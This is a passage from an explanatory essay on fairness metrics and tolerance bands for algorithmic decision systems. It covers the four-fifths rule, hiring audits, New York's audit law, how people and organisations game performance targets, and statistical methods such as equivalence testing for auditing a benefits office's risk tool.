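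Some objections would have applied even if the model had equal error rates for every group. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and to drop age. In March 2022 it still called for an end to the experiment. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate.

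### A floor of 0.8 for hiring

Amsterdam had no fixed number for an acceptable gap, but American employment regulation has had one since 1978, when federal agencies adopted guidelines on how employers select staff. The number applies to the *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If an employer selects 60% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 45/60, or 0.75.

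Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 "will generally be regarded by the Federal enforcement agencies as evidence of adverse impact". A higher ratio generally will not. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, reprint the full paragraph, and most of it consists of exceptions:

- A smaller difference can still count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer has discouraged a group from applying.
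- A larger difference may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, or if special recruitment has made a group's applicants untypical.
- When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at a longer period, or at the same procedure in similar use elsewhere.
- When an employer has not kept the required data, the agencies may infer adverse impact if the group is under-represented in the job.

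The exceptions matter a great deal. If a firm hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.6 and the firm would fail a strict test, although hiring two more women would have made the ratio 1.0. If a firm hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.9 and the firm would pass, although chance would almost never produce such a difference.

Watkins and colleagues point out that the ratio also depends on whether one counts acceptances or rejections. If an early screening test passes 98% of men and 90% of women, the impact ratio is 0.92, well above the floor, but the test rejects women five times as often as men.

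### Why 0.8 is not the legal test

In American law, a practice has a *disparate impact* when it looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group. Watkins and colleagues argue that computer scientists have confused this body of law with a single ratio. A ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact. Outside court, agencies with few resources use the 0.8 threshold to decide which employers to examine more closely.

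In court, a person challenging an employer's practice has to show a statistical disparity and a causal link to that practice. This requires a comparison group, which the parties can dispute. A claim about women firefighters in Brooklyn might use the population of Brooklyn or of the whole city, and some claims have failed because the comparison group was too broad. The court also needs a suitable statistical test. In a 2016 San Francisco case, one expert's test found a significant disparity and the other expert's did not. If the disparity stands, the employer can still defend the practice as necessary for the business, and less discriminatory alternatives then become important. An employer may therefore win with a ratio of 0.7 or lose with a ratio of 0.85.

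The rule also changed when it was implemented in software. A widely used definition from 2015 compares each group with the *majority* group instead of the group with the highest selection rate. Suppose an employer selects 40% of the majority, 60% of one minority and 40% of another. The second minority's ratio is 0.67 under the regulation, which is below the floor, but 1.0 under the software definition.

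By early 2022, people had downloaded toolkits for checking fairness at least 600,000 times, and most of the toolkits that Watkins and colleagues surveyed suggested the 80% threshold. One of them, Aequitas, also applied a band from 0.8 to 1.25 to other metrics, including the false positive rate, and passed any model whose results fell within it. Microsoft's Fairlearn suggested no threshold, and Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who had looked for one there and then borrowed the 80% threshold from another toolkit.

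Regulators meant a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to start an investigation. Developers who treat 0.8 as the definition of fairness are likely to adjust their data until the ratio reaches it, and investigators can then learn much less from the ratio.

### How averaging hides a breach

The four-fifths rule also leaves room for a mistake in arithmetic. Suppose an employer fills two jobs:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
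|---|---|---|---|
| Job X | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Job Y | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Both jobs | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.0 |

Women fare badly in job X and men in job Y. The results for each job are far below the floor, but the combined results look perfect because the two disparities cancel out. A woman who wanted job X gains nothing from the employer's preference for women in job Y.

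Pooling jobs can also create a breach when no single job has one. Suppose 180 men and 20 women apply for one job, which selects half of each group, and 20 men and 180 women apply for another, which selects a tenth of each group. Both jobs have an impact ratio of 1.0. Together they select 92 of 200 men and 28 of 200 women, a ratio of 0.30. The employer should ask why so few women apply for the first job, but its selection procedure treats men and women alike.

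### Four million job applications

The problem occurs in real data. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants for other employers. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, trust and planning ability. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The company recommends applicants who score above 0.5. The others, about 42%, are unlikely to reach a human recruiter.

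Taken together, the models pass the test. They recommended 58.3% of White, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants, so the lowest impact ratio is 0.90. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier published a similar result.

Bommasani and colleagues then checked each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the false positives that hundreds of tests will produce by chance.

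| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio over all applications | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |

If Black and Asian applicants to those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most-selected group, another 11,513 Black and 29,320 Asian applications would have been recommended. Grouping the positions into broad occupations hid the problem in most cases. In computing and mathematical jobs, for example, Black applicants had an overall ratio of 0.81, just above the 0.8 floor, but 16.7% of the positions showed adverse impact. Only architecture and engineering had an overall ratio below 0.8.

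The company had tried to remove bias from each model before release, and outside researchers it funded had confirmed that the seven models they inspected were constrained during training to avoid adverse impact. As in Amsterdam, a limit that held in development didn't always hold in use. A likely reason is that the people who apply for a particular job differ from those in the data used for the check.

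Checking every position separately, however, means working with small numbers. Only 772 of the 1,746 positions had enough Black applicants to test, and about 60% of all applicants had not stated their race. Bommasani and colleagues therefore think they have undercounted breaches. They don't claim that any employer broke the law, because they couldn't see who was hired, how well the models predicted good work, or whether a less discriminatory model was available.

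Even a separate check on every position would miss that some applicants in these records were not recommended for any position they applied to. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, more than independent decisions would produce. Models from the same company tend to reject the same people, and in a few cases different employers were using the same model. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. No single employer can see this harm in its own figures, and it can happen to someone of any race, so a limit on group gaps does not protect against it.

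### New York's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must check the software for bias before its first use and then every year, and the employer must publish a summary that includes the impact ratios. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists a penalty of up to $1,500 per violation.

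The impact ratio is the only metric that auditors must report. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, find this choice understandable because an auditor can calculate the ratio without knowing who would have been good at the job. But the ratio is a weak test for the same reason. Narayanan observed that a hiring tool that picked applicants at random would pass.

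The law also doesn't turn the four-fifths rule into a tolerance band. According to Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, an audit that finds a ratio outside the 80% range has no consequences under this law. Employers must publish their audits whatever the ratio, and one that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied. Publication may still embarrass an employer into changing its tool, or give a rejected applicant grounds for a complaint under other laws.

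Galdon Clavell and González Sendino run a company that sells audits, so they have an interest in stricter rules, but the gaps they describe are specific. The law doesn't say where the data must come from or how old they may be, and some published audits seem to describe applicants from outside New York. The auditor usually has to trust figures that the employer or vendor supplies. An auditor may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Women of two or more races make up 1.8% of the city's population, and men of two or more races make up 1.6%. If a tool's applicants matched the population and the auditor counted men and women separately, the auditor could leave out both groups, although together they exceed 3%.

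The city's guidance makes the averaging problem worse. It lets a vendor give an auditor pooled data from several employers, and Bommasani and colleagues read its worked example as merging all the data before calculating the ratio. If employers used the same vendor's tool for jobs X and Y, the published audit could report a ratio of 1.0. Bommasani and colleagues' first recommendation is that auditors and regulators measure each position separately.

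Many employers may not publish even a misleading average. Bommasani and colleagues cite research on *null compliance*, where an outsider can't easily tell whether an employer that publishes no audit is breaking the law or has decided that its software doesn't count. This ambiguity arises because employers have discretion over whether the law covers them. A low rate of published audits is therefore poor evidence of how many employers are breaking the law, and equally poor evidence that the law is working.

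### Disparate impact since 2025

Local Law 144 leaves it to other laws to deal with a bad ratio, chiefly Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination and is the origin of the four-fifths rule. In 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", put the theory of disparate-impact liability under scrutiny, including its use under Title VII. Bommasani and colleagues considered it unclear in their 2026 study how this would affect employment discrimination policy.

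The order matters for the four-fifths rule because the rule depends on agencies that are willing to investigate. An employer can calculate an impact ratio of 0.6 whatever the government's policy is. If the agencies stop pursuing such cases, applicants will have to sue the employer themselves, and courts have never used 0.8 as the test.

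## Do people and organisations game several measures less than one?

Amsterdam's tests and the four-fifths rule check the results of a selection procedure. Managers also use metrics to judge people, who can change what they do or report to get a better score. Likierman (2009), in *The Five Traps of Performance Measurement*, advises managers to use a variety of metrics because gaming several at once is much harder than gaming one. Thomas and Uminsky repeat this advice for AI. The claim sounds plausible, but Likierman supports it with examples rather than data.

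### A law firm drops its hours target

His main example is the international law firm Clifford Chance. In 2002 someone leaked a memo in which associates (lawyers below the rank of partner) in its New York office criticised their target for hours billed to clients. The target was 2,420 hours a year, according to The Lawyer's *Clifford Chance New York puts pro bono on associates agenda*, or about 50 a week with four weeks' holiday. The associates claimed this pressure encouraged lawyers to pad their hours and to give senior associates work that cheaper junior ones could have done. The firm replaced the target with seven criteria: respect and mentoring, quality of work, client service, integrity, contribution to the community, commitment to diversity, and contribution to the firm.

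This case illustrates the idea but doesn't test it, because Likierman gives no figures for padding before or after the change. The new criteria were also qualitative, as MacCallum reports in *Clifford Chance bins billing targets in bid to boost lawyers*, so the firm changed the kind of measure as well as the number. If padding fell, it may have been because the firm no longer set a target for hours, and a single qualitative criterion might have worked as well as seven.

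The new criteria applied only in the United States. In London, associates still needed a minimum number of hours to get a bonus until the firm dropped that condition. Above the Law's *Associate Bonus Watch 2009* (2010) reported the change in April 2010. Comparing padding in the two cities before the change would have been more informative than the anecdote.

Even a fall in padding would be hard to interpret, because people often confuse three different results:

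- Gaming decreases. Lawyers bill the hours they worked and don't start manipulating anything else.
- Gaming moves elsewhere. Lawyers stop padding bills but choose the community projects that partners are most likely to notice.
- The firm detects gaming sooner. Lawyers pad as much as before, but a client survey reveals it within a month instead of a year.

Someone who counts only padded bills can't tell the first result from the second. In the third, the number of known cases may rise even though nobody is behaving worse.

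### Why effort follows the bonus

Economists have a model of how rewards move effort from one task to another. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employer who wants several things from an employee but can't measure all of them equally well. Suppose an employee of the benefits office clears claims and also explains decisions to claimants. The model then has four steps:

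1. The employee chooses how much effort to put into each task, at some personal cost.
2. The office sees only a metric for each task, which equals the effort plus a random error.
3. The office pays a fixed salary, plus a bonus of α₁ for each unit of the first metric and α₂ for each unit of the second.
4. The employee puts more effort into a task until another unit would cost as much as it pays.

Clearing claims and explaining decisions both take time and attention, so the more claims an employee clears, the harder it is to explain decisions well. A bonus for clearing claims therefore reduces the effort that goes into explanations.

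If the office can't measure explanations at all, it can't pay a bonus for them. Leaving aside errors in counting claims, the best bonus for clearing them is

α₁ = B₁ − kB₂,

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the office of one more unit of clearing and explaining, and k is the amount of explaining that the employee gives up for each extra unit of clearing. Suppose a unit of clearing is worth €10, a unit of explaining is worth €20, and k is 0.5. The best bonus is then zero, even though the office can count cleared claims perfectly. If explaining were worth only €6, the best bonus would be €7.

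This result depends on an assumption that economists had often left out. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some work without a bonus because they enjoy it up to a point. An employee on a fixed salary will therefore explain some decisions, but a bonus for something else can lead them to explain fewer.

Now suppose the office surveys claimants about how well they understood their decisions. An inaccurate survey makes the employee's pay depend partly on luck, and an employee who dislikes risk has to be paid more to accept this. With the same figures as before, Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula gives these bonuses:

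| Noise in the survey | Best bonus per unit of clearing | Best bonus per unit of explaining |
|---|---|---|
| None | €10 | €20 |
| 1 | €5 | €10 |
| 9 | €1 | €2 |
| No survey | €0 | €0 |

(Noise combines the survey's error with the employee's dislike of risk, on a scale where 1 halves both bonuses.)

The office can reward both tasks strongly if the survey is accurate, but if the survey is poor, it should reward both weakly, including the one it can measure perfectly. An extra metric helps only if it measures the neglected task well enough. A second metric for clearing claims, such as claims closed per hour, wouldn't help with explanations at all.

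In Holmstrom and Milgrom's most extreme case, a builder renovates a house, and the owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not courtesy or attention to detail. If the builder can shift effort freely between punctuality and these unmeasured qualities, any bonus for finishing on time draws all effort away from them, so a fixed fee is better. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this explains why such bonuses are uncommon in home renovation but common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality.

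They also suggest changing the job instead of the metrics. The office could pay one employee a bonus for clearing claims and another a fixed salary for explaining decisions. Neither would then have a reason to neglect one task for the other, though claimants might have to deal with two people.

### Fifty kinds of target for English hospitals

From 2001, the British government gave each English hospital trust (an organisation that runs one or more hospitals) a yearly star rating that summarised about 50 kinds of targets. It later also rated ambulance services and other health organisations. It published the ratings, and managers with poor results risked losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reviewed the evidence up to 2004.

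The reported improvements were large. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments, and by spring 2004 this had fallen to 5.3%. In March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than a year for a planned hospital admission. The shares who had waited that long in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, were 10%, 16% and 22%.

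Bevan and Hood describe three kinds of gaming that were common under Soviet production targets, and find signs of each in England:

- *Ratchet effects* occur when officials base next year's target on this year's results, which gives managers a reason not to do too well. A Soviet saying held that a wise director fulfils 105% of the plan but never 125%. Earlier research had found the same effect in English hospitals' cost targets.
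- *Threshold effects* occur when results crowd around the target. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and they tried to meet this figure but not to exceed it. Some allegedly moved depots from the countryside to towns, which left rural patients waiting longer.
- *Output distortion* means neglecting whatever has no target. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

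Threshold effects are the human counterpart of metrics that end up at the edge of their tolerance bands, and they are hard to avoid without causing ratchet effects. If the benefits office sets one fixed ceiling for all branches, the better branches can let their results slip towards it. If it bases each branch's ceiling on last year's results, branches learn not to improve too much.

Some organisations also falsified their figures. Inspectors found that staff at a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to less than eight minutes. Auditors found reporting errors at 19 of 41 hospital trusts and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three.

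Surveys of patients provided an independent check on the four-hour target. In 2002–03, 139 of 158 hospital trusts officially saw 90% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey said they were seen that quickly. Two years later the official figure was 96% and the patients' figure was 77%. The gap of about 20 points cast doubt on the official figures, but the eight-point rise in the patients' figure suggests that waits did get shorter. Gaming may not explain the whole gap, because patients can misremember and many hospitals had poor systems for recording times.

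Fifty kinds of targets did not stop gaming. The rated organisations supplied much of the data, and nobody audited it systematically. Most measures of clinical quality were also poor, so a hospital could get three stars, the top rating, while one of its services was scandalously bad. Research that Bevan and Hood cite found no relationship between hospitals' stars and the quality of their critical care for adults. But the government never gave a comparable group of hospitals a single target, so nobody can tell from the star ratings whether managers would have gamed one target more than 50.

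### Can a gamed target still help?

Kelman and Friedman, in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, judged the four-hour target more favourably. Across all 155 English hospital trusts between 2003 and 2006, they found much shorter waits and no evidence of any of the side effects critics had predicted. They distinguish gaming, which makes a measured result look better than it is, from effort substitution, which takes effort away from unmeasured work. Bevan and Hood count both as gaming.

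The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Bevan and Hood's clearest evidence of false records concerns ambulances and waiting lists. For emergency departments, they rely on surveys of doctors, inspectors' reports and a peak in waiting times at exactly four hours. For example, hospitals cancelled operations and kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them in time. Data on all 155 trusts might not reveal practices that only a few used.

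In later research, *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) used the bunching of waiting times around four hours to estimate what would have happened without the target. Affected patients spent 21 minutes less in the emergency department. Doctors treated them more intensively and admitted more of them to hospital, and mortality fell by 14%. *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, describes an earlier version of the research and reports that deaths within a year fell from 9% to 8.7%, or by about 15,000 in 2012–13. That is a relative fall of only about 3%, so the two figures must measure mortality differently.

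NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments* describes a target that hospitals met by discharging, transferring or admitting a patient within four hours. An auditor who saw admissions rise just before the limit would reasonably suspect gaming. Some of these admissions may have been driven more by the time limit than by the patient's needs, yet the target still appears to have saved lives. An office therefore has to look at what happens to people, as well as at suspicious patterns in its data, to find out whether a target does more good than harm.

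### Checks that nobody can prepare for

Bevan and Hood want to keep the targets but check them better. They recommend regular audits of the data, visits at random times, and some uncertainty about what the assessors will measure. They compare this uncertainty to that around speed cameras, where a driver may know where a camera is but not whether it is on or what speed triggers it. The government would publish its procedure in advance and the details afterwards.

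Bevan and Hood illustrate the risk of a published threshold with Harold Shipman, a family doctor who killed at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. A researcher applied statistical monitoring to old records of deaths and found that it would have identified Shipman in 1988. But Shipman seems to have been able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion, so they think he would probably have kept his numbers below any threshold he knew about. The method works on old data partly because nobody knew at the time that anyone would use the data this way.

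A published tolerance band has the same weakness, since anyone who knows the ceiling can aim just below it. The benefits office should still publish its bands, because claimants need to know what it considers acceptable. But it could choose closed claims at random to investigate again, without telling the vendor or its own staff in advance which ones. At first this would only reveal gaming sooner, but it might also reduce gaming if staff came to expect the office to catch them.

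### Teachers and their pupils' results

American schools are a clearer example of what can happen when one metric matters too much. Thomas and Uminsky report that as pupils' test scores became the main way to judge teachers, teachers and principals in at least six states altered scores. This also harms honest teachers, because when a class arrives with inflated scores, its next results look like a decline and the new teacher may lose her job.

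Classroom observation could reduce the gain from cheating and reveal good teaching that tests miss, but many states started with observation and added test scores. Before these reforms, evaluators relied mainly on observation and rated nearly all teachers satisfactory, according to the UNC School of Education. Education Week (2021) reports that the Obama administration then offered states $4.35 billion in competitive grants for policy changes that included using pupils' results in evaluations.

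Because states adopted the reforms at different times, Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues (2023) could compare changes in states that had introduced them with changes in states that hadn't yet. Their paper, *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale*, used data from 44 states and Washington, D.C. On average, the reforms had no detectable effect on pupils. The estimates are precise enough to rule out an improvement of 0.015 standard deviations in achievement, which would move a typical pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 50.6th. They also rule out a rise of one percentage point in high-school graduation. More rigorous evaluation systems did not produce clearly better results than less rigorous ones.

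A more intensive programme, Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching, was also disappointing. The Gates Foundation designed and funded it. Schools judged teachers by their pupils' progress and by structured observations, and were meant to use the results for training, pay and staffing decisions. In *Improving Teaching Effectiveness*, Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues (2018) evaluated the programme up to the 2015–16 school year and concluded that it had not reached its goals for achievement or graduation. They suggest that the programme may have failed because it was better at measuring teaching than at using the information to help pupils. They also warn against underestimating teachers' resistance to using these measures in decisions about tenure and dismissal.

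Neither evaluation measured gaming or compared several metrics with test scores alone. If teachers had moved a lot of effort from unmeasured work to test preparation, scores would probably have risen, and they didn't. But that isn't strong evidence that observation prevented gaming. Bleiberg and colleagues list several possible reasons for the null result, including political opposition, limited capacity and the lack of higher pay to compensate teachers for less secure jobs. Teachers have little reason to game a rating that has few consequences, or to change how they teach because of it.

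### Guardrails in online experiments

Technology companies use several metrics on a much larger scale in product experiments. They show a new version of a product to some randomly chosen users, keep the old version for others, and compare the two groups. Spotify's *What is Multi-Metric Decision Making?* divides the metrics into three kinds. A *success metric* is what the team wants to improve, a *guardrail metric* is something the change must not damage, and a *quality metric* provides context.

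In Spotify's example, a team changes the order of search results. The share of users who click on the first result rises by 1.2 percentage points, but streams that start from a search fall by 0.8%. A team that looked only at clicks would release the change. With streams as a guardrail, the team has to ask whether people are clicking on results they don't really want.

A company can turn a guardrail into a tolerance band by choosing a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest loss it will accept on that metric. The new version passes only if the data rule out a larger loss. Suppose the margin for streams is 1%. A large experiment estimates a loss of 0.3%, with a confidence interval from a 0.8% loss to a 0.2% gain, so the new version passes. A small experiment gives the same estimate, but its interval runs from a 1.8% loss to a 1.2% gain. The new version fails because the loss could still be more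 than 1%.

Spotify describes a different check, an *inferiority test*, which looks for evidence that the new version is worse. The small experiment provides no such evidence, so the change would pass. A team that wants its change approved could therefore get past an inferiority test by including too few users to detect any harm. A small experiment makes approval less likely under a non-inferiority margin.

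Using several guardrails also makes false alarms more likely. If a company tests ten metrics that have not really changed, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Statisticians usually correct for this by requiring stronger evidence for every metric. Spotify does this for success metrics but not for guardrails, because stricter tests for harm would miss more real harm.

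Spotify says that it rolls back 42% of experiments after a guardrail gets worse, and infers that nearly half of the changes that improve the main metric also cause harm. This doesn't follow, because the 42% refers to all experiments. If 30 of 100 changes improved the main metric and five of those were among the 42 rolled back, the share of improvements that also caused harm would be 17%. Some rollbacks may also be false alarms.

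The 42% is still evidence that guardrails stop changes that teams might otherwise have released. But it covers only problems that the company detected, and doesn't show that teams proposed fewer harmful changes. Spotify also doesn't report whether users were better off a year later. A company could test this by randomly assigning teams to make decisions with or without guardrails, then comparing how many of their users stayed.

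Small losses can also accumulate even when every change passes. If a team releases 20 changes in a year and each reduces streams by 0.5%, each is within a 1% margin, but together they reduce streams by almost 10%. The company could detect this by keeping a small random group of users on the old version all year and applying a second limit to the total difference.

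## Who should choose the metrics and bands, and can the choice be manipulated?

A company that tests changes to its own product also chooses which losses to measure and how large a loss to accept, as does a vendor that tests its own risk tool for a benefits office. Either can make a system pass by picking an easy metric or a wide band, so it matters who makes these choices, when, and what reasons they give.

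### What a band's width should rest on

The benefits office has a 5-point ceiling on the gap in false positive rates between its two districts, but it has never given a reason for that number, which is round and sounds strict. Other round numbers are also in use, and they can lead to different verdicts. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI specialists usually require a ratio of at least 80% between groups or allow a difference of up to 10 points. A tool that selects 40% of one group and 33% of another meets both limits. A tool that selects 10% and 6% has a smaller gap in points, but it fails the ratio limit because its ratio is only 60%.

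The best way to start choosing a band is to estimate the harm it would allow. Suppose the southern district has 10,000 correct claims a month, and a flag delays a claimant's money for six weeks. If the southern false positive rate is 5 percentage points above the northern one, 500 more southerners have to wait each month than would at the northern rate. If the office's emergency fund can support only 200 of them, the office has a reason to lower the ceiling on the gap to 2 points. If a flag led only to a reminder letter, a gap of 5 or even 10 points might be acceptable.

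The law can rule out a band that is too wide, but it rarely shows that a narrower one is good enough. Agencies use the four-fifths rule, for instance, to decide when to look more closely. The performance of available tools also matters, because a 2-point ceiling is no use if every tool on the market has a gap of at least 4 points. But the lack of a better tool doesn't make a 4-point gap harmless. The office could accept 4 points for a year and publish 2 points as its aim.

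Dai and Xiao list similar considerations: measured risk, the priorities of the people involved, legal norms and the details of each deployment. They add that the nature of a divergence matters as well as its size. They don't explain how to turn any of this into a number, so somebody still has to use judgement.

That judgement can decide the verdict. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, looked for proxy discrimination, where a factor in an insurance price partly stands in for race. They measured how much the factor's effect on the price changed once their analysis included the racial make-up of each area. They flagged an insurer only if the change was statistically significant and larger than 10%, a figure they openly call "a researcher judgment". All 34 Illinois car insurers in their data had a significant change, but only 16 exceeded 10%. The other 18 owed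 their clean result to the threshold. (Another passage in the paper puts the number of insurers that became significant under its corrected method at 17, so the count needs checking.)

### Asking the people affected

Luo and colleagues asked 30 people without AI expertise to audit a model that rated German borrowers as good or bad credit risks. They analysed 26 participants' answers, excluding four people who cared about what information the model used rather than about its results. Each participant spent almost two hours with the model, choosing which characteristics to protect, picking or inventing a fairness metric for each one, and setting the most unfairness they would accept on a scale from 0% to 100%.

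The participants wanted to protect many characteristics that the law does not, and they matched different metrics to different characteristics. Their thresholds varied widely but were stricter than those specialists usually apply. An earlier study of 18 people, *EARN Fairness* (2024), found no agreement on a metric or even on a type of metric. Its participants set separate thresholds for groups, subgroups and individuals, and no two chose the same three.

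An office therefore can't simply look up the public's preferred number. Participants also had nothing to lose by giving strict answers. Luo and colleagues asked how much unfairness they could accept, without hinting that a stricter limit might make the model less accurate, and didn't mention that metrics can conflict until the next task. The group wasn't typical of borrowers either, since 27 of the 30 participants were 40 or younger and all but one had a degree.

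The office would learn more by showing claimants two real tools. Of the tools it considered earlier, C has a gap of 1 point and B a gap of 4, but of every 1,000 people each tool flags, 30 more have a correct claim under C than under B. Claimants may still disagree about which is better, but their disagreement would at least be about a choice the office has to make. Officials who answer to the public should then set the ceiling and explain it. The vendor shouldn't set it, because it earns more if the tool passes.

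### What a sample can show

Whoever sets the ceiling, an auditor has to check it with a limited number of cases. Suppose the false positive rate is about 20% in both districts, and the auditor reviews n correct claims from each. The 95% margin of error on the gap is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / n).

With 200 claims from each district, the margin is 7.8 points. Even if the auditor measures no gap, the true gap could be 7 points in either direction, so this audit can't confirm that the gap is within a 5-point band. Increasing the sample tenfold, to 2,000 claims from each district, cuts the margin by about two-thirds, to 2.5 points.

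Checking the false negative rate takes more work, because the auditor has to find overpaid claims, which are much rarer.

The usual formulas can also mislead. Huang and Hooker point out that standard audits of prices treat whatever the auditor's model can't explain as random noise, although a pricing algorithm normally gives the same customer profile the same quote every time. Correcting for this raised some standard errors and lowered others, by a factor of up to 2.6. The usual test for proxy discrimination had flagged none of the 34 insurers.

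An office with many bands also has the false-alarm problem of online guardrails. Ten independent tests, each with the usual 5% false-alarm rate, have a 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm. The chance is lower if the metrics overlap, as fairness metrics often do, because their false alarms then tend to occur together. Lowering each test's rate to 0.5% keeps the total chance below 5% but misses more real breaches. Cen and Alur warn that reusing the same data for several audits invalidates the usual statistical guarantees, especially if the results of one audit determine whether there will be another.

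### Why "no breach detected" is not a pass

An ordinary significance test assumes there is no gap and raises an alarm only if the data make this hard to believe. Like Spotify's inferiority test, it may detect nothing simply because the sample is too small. With a very large sample, it raises an alarm even over a gap of 1 point that is well inside the band.

Equivalence testing, which Huang and Hooker borrow from drug regulation, starts from the assumption that the gap is too large. It's a two-sided version of the non-inferiority margin in online experiments. For a 5-point band, it works like this:

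1. The auditor assumes that the gap is at least 5 points in one direction or the other.
2. The auditor measures the gap and calculates a 90% confidence interval, which leaves a 5% risk of error at each end.
3. The tool passes only if the whole interval lies between −5 and +5 points.

Huang and Hooker add two other verdicts. A tool fails if the whole interval lies outside the band. If the interval crosses the edge of the band, the verdict is "insufficient information", and the auditor has to collect more data or follow a procedure agreed beforehand.

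| Correct claims per district | Measured gap | 90% interval | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 points | −2.6 to 10.6 | No gap detected | Insufficient information |
| 2,000 | 4 points | 1.9 to 6.1 | Gap detected | Insufficient information |
| 2,000 | 8 points | 5.9 to 10.1 | Gap detected | Fail |
| 20,000 | 1 point | 0.3 to 1.7 | Gap detected | Pass |

At these error rates, no tool can pass with fewer than about 350 correct claims per district, even if its measured gap is zero. For an 80% chance of passing, a tool with a true gap of 1 point needs about 1,300 claims per district, one with a gap of 3 points needs about 5,000, and one with a gap of 4 points needs about 20,000. An optimiser tends to push a metric to the edge of its band, but an equivalence test requires many more claims there, so a vendor that wants quick approval has a reason to stay well inside.

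If a tool must pass ten equivalence tests, one whose true gap is too large on any band has at most a 5% chance of passing them all, so the auditor doesn't need a stricter standard for each test. But a good tool with a 90% chance of passing each test has only a 35% chance of passing all ten if the tests are independent, so the office should use equivalence tests only for the few bands that matter most.

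### Who has to prove what

Cen and Alur compare the starting assumption of a statistical test to a legal presumption. If the auditor presumes that a tool complies, the auditor has to prove otherwise, and the vendor gains by handing over as little data as possible. If the auditor presumes that the tool doesn't comply, the vendor has to supply the evidence. Cen and Alur criticise New York's audit law for requiring a statistically significant audit without stating which presumption applies. A significance test can reject its starting assumption but can't confirm it, so if a tool is fair and the auditor presumes that it complies, the audit may never produce a significant result, however much data the employer provides.

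Whether a test should presume compliance or a violation depends on which is worse, a false accusation or a missed violation. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, develop a test for each concern. One is meant to certify a violation, so it limits false accusations, and the other screens for early signs of trouble, so it is designed to miss as few violations as possible. A method in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) likewise starts by assuming that the gap lies within the tolerance range, whereas an equivalence test starts by assuming that it lies outside. A regulator who wants to fine the benefits office should have to certify a violation. The office should ask for an equivalence test before it buys a tool, and screen for problems once the tool is in use.

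If a tool must be proven compliant before it is used, claimants might remain under a worse manual procedure while the office collects data. A district with 150 correct claims a year would need more than two years of data before any tool could pass. The office could combine several years of data or run a cautious trial. It shouldn't report a pass or quietly drop the district from the audit.

### Choosing after seeing the results

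An auditor who tries several analyses can report only the most flattering one. Researchers who do this to get a significant result are p-hacking. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes the equivalent for fairness tests and distinguishes manipulation within a single metric from a search across metrics for one that makes the system look fair. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) cites a 2024 paper by Black, Gillis and Hall titled *D-hacking*, a related term in discrimination testing.

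A vendor can manipulate the choice in many ways. If the tool's false positive rates differ between the districts but its precision doesn't, the vendor can report only precision. It can compare men with women but not parents with non-parents. It can also test the tool only at the one risk score where the districts happen to match.

Even when the metric, groups and threshold are fixed, the vendor can choose the sample. Suppose the true gap is 8 points and the ceiling is 5. In a sample of 200 correct claims per district, the measured gap has a 23% chance of falling below 5 points. If the vendor draws ten such samples and reports the smallest gap, the chance rises to 92%. With 2,000 claims per district, the chance with ten samples is about 9%. A larger sample helps, but the office also needs to know how many tests the vendor ran.

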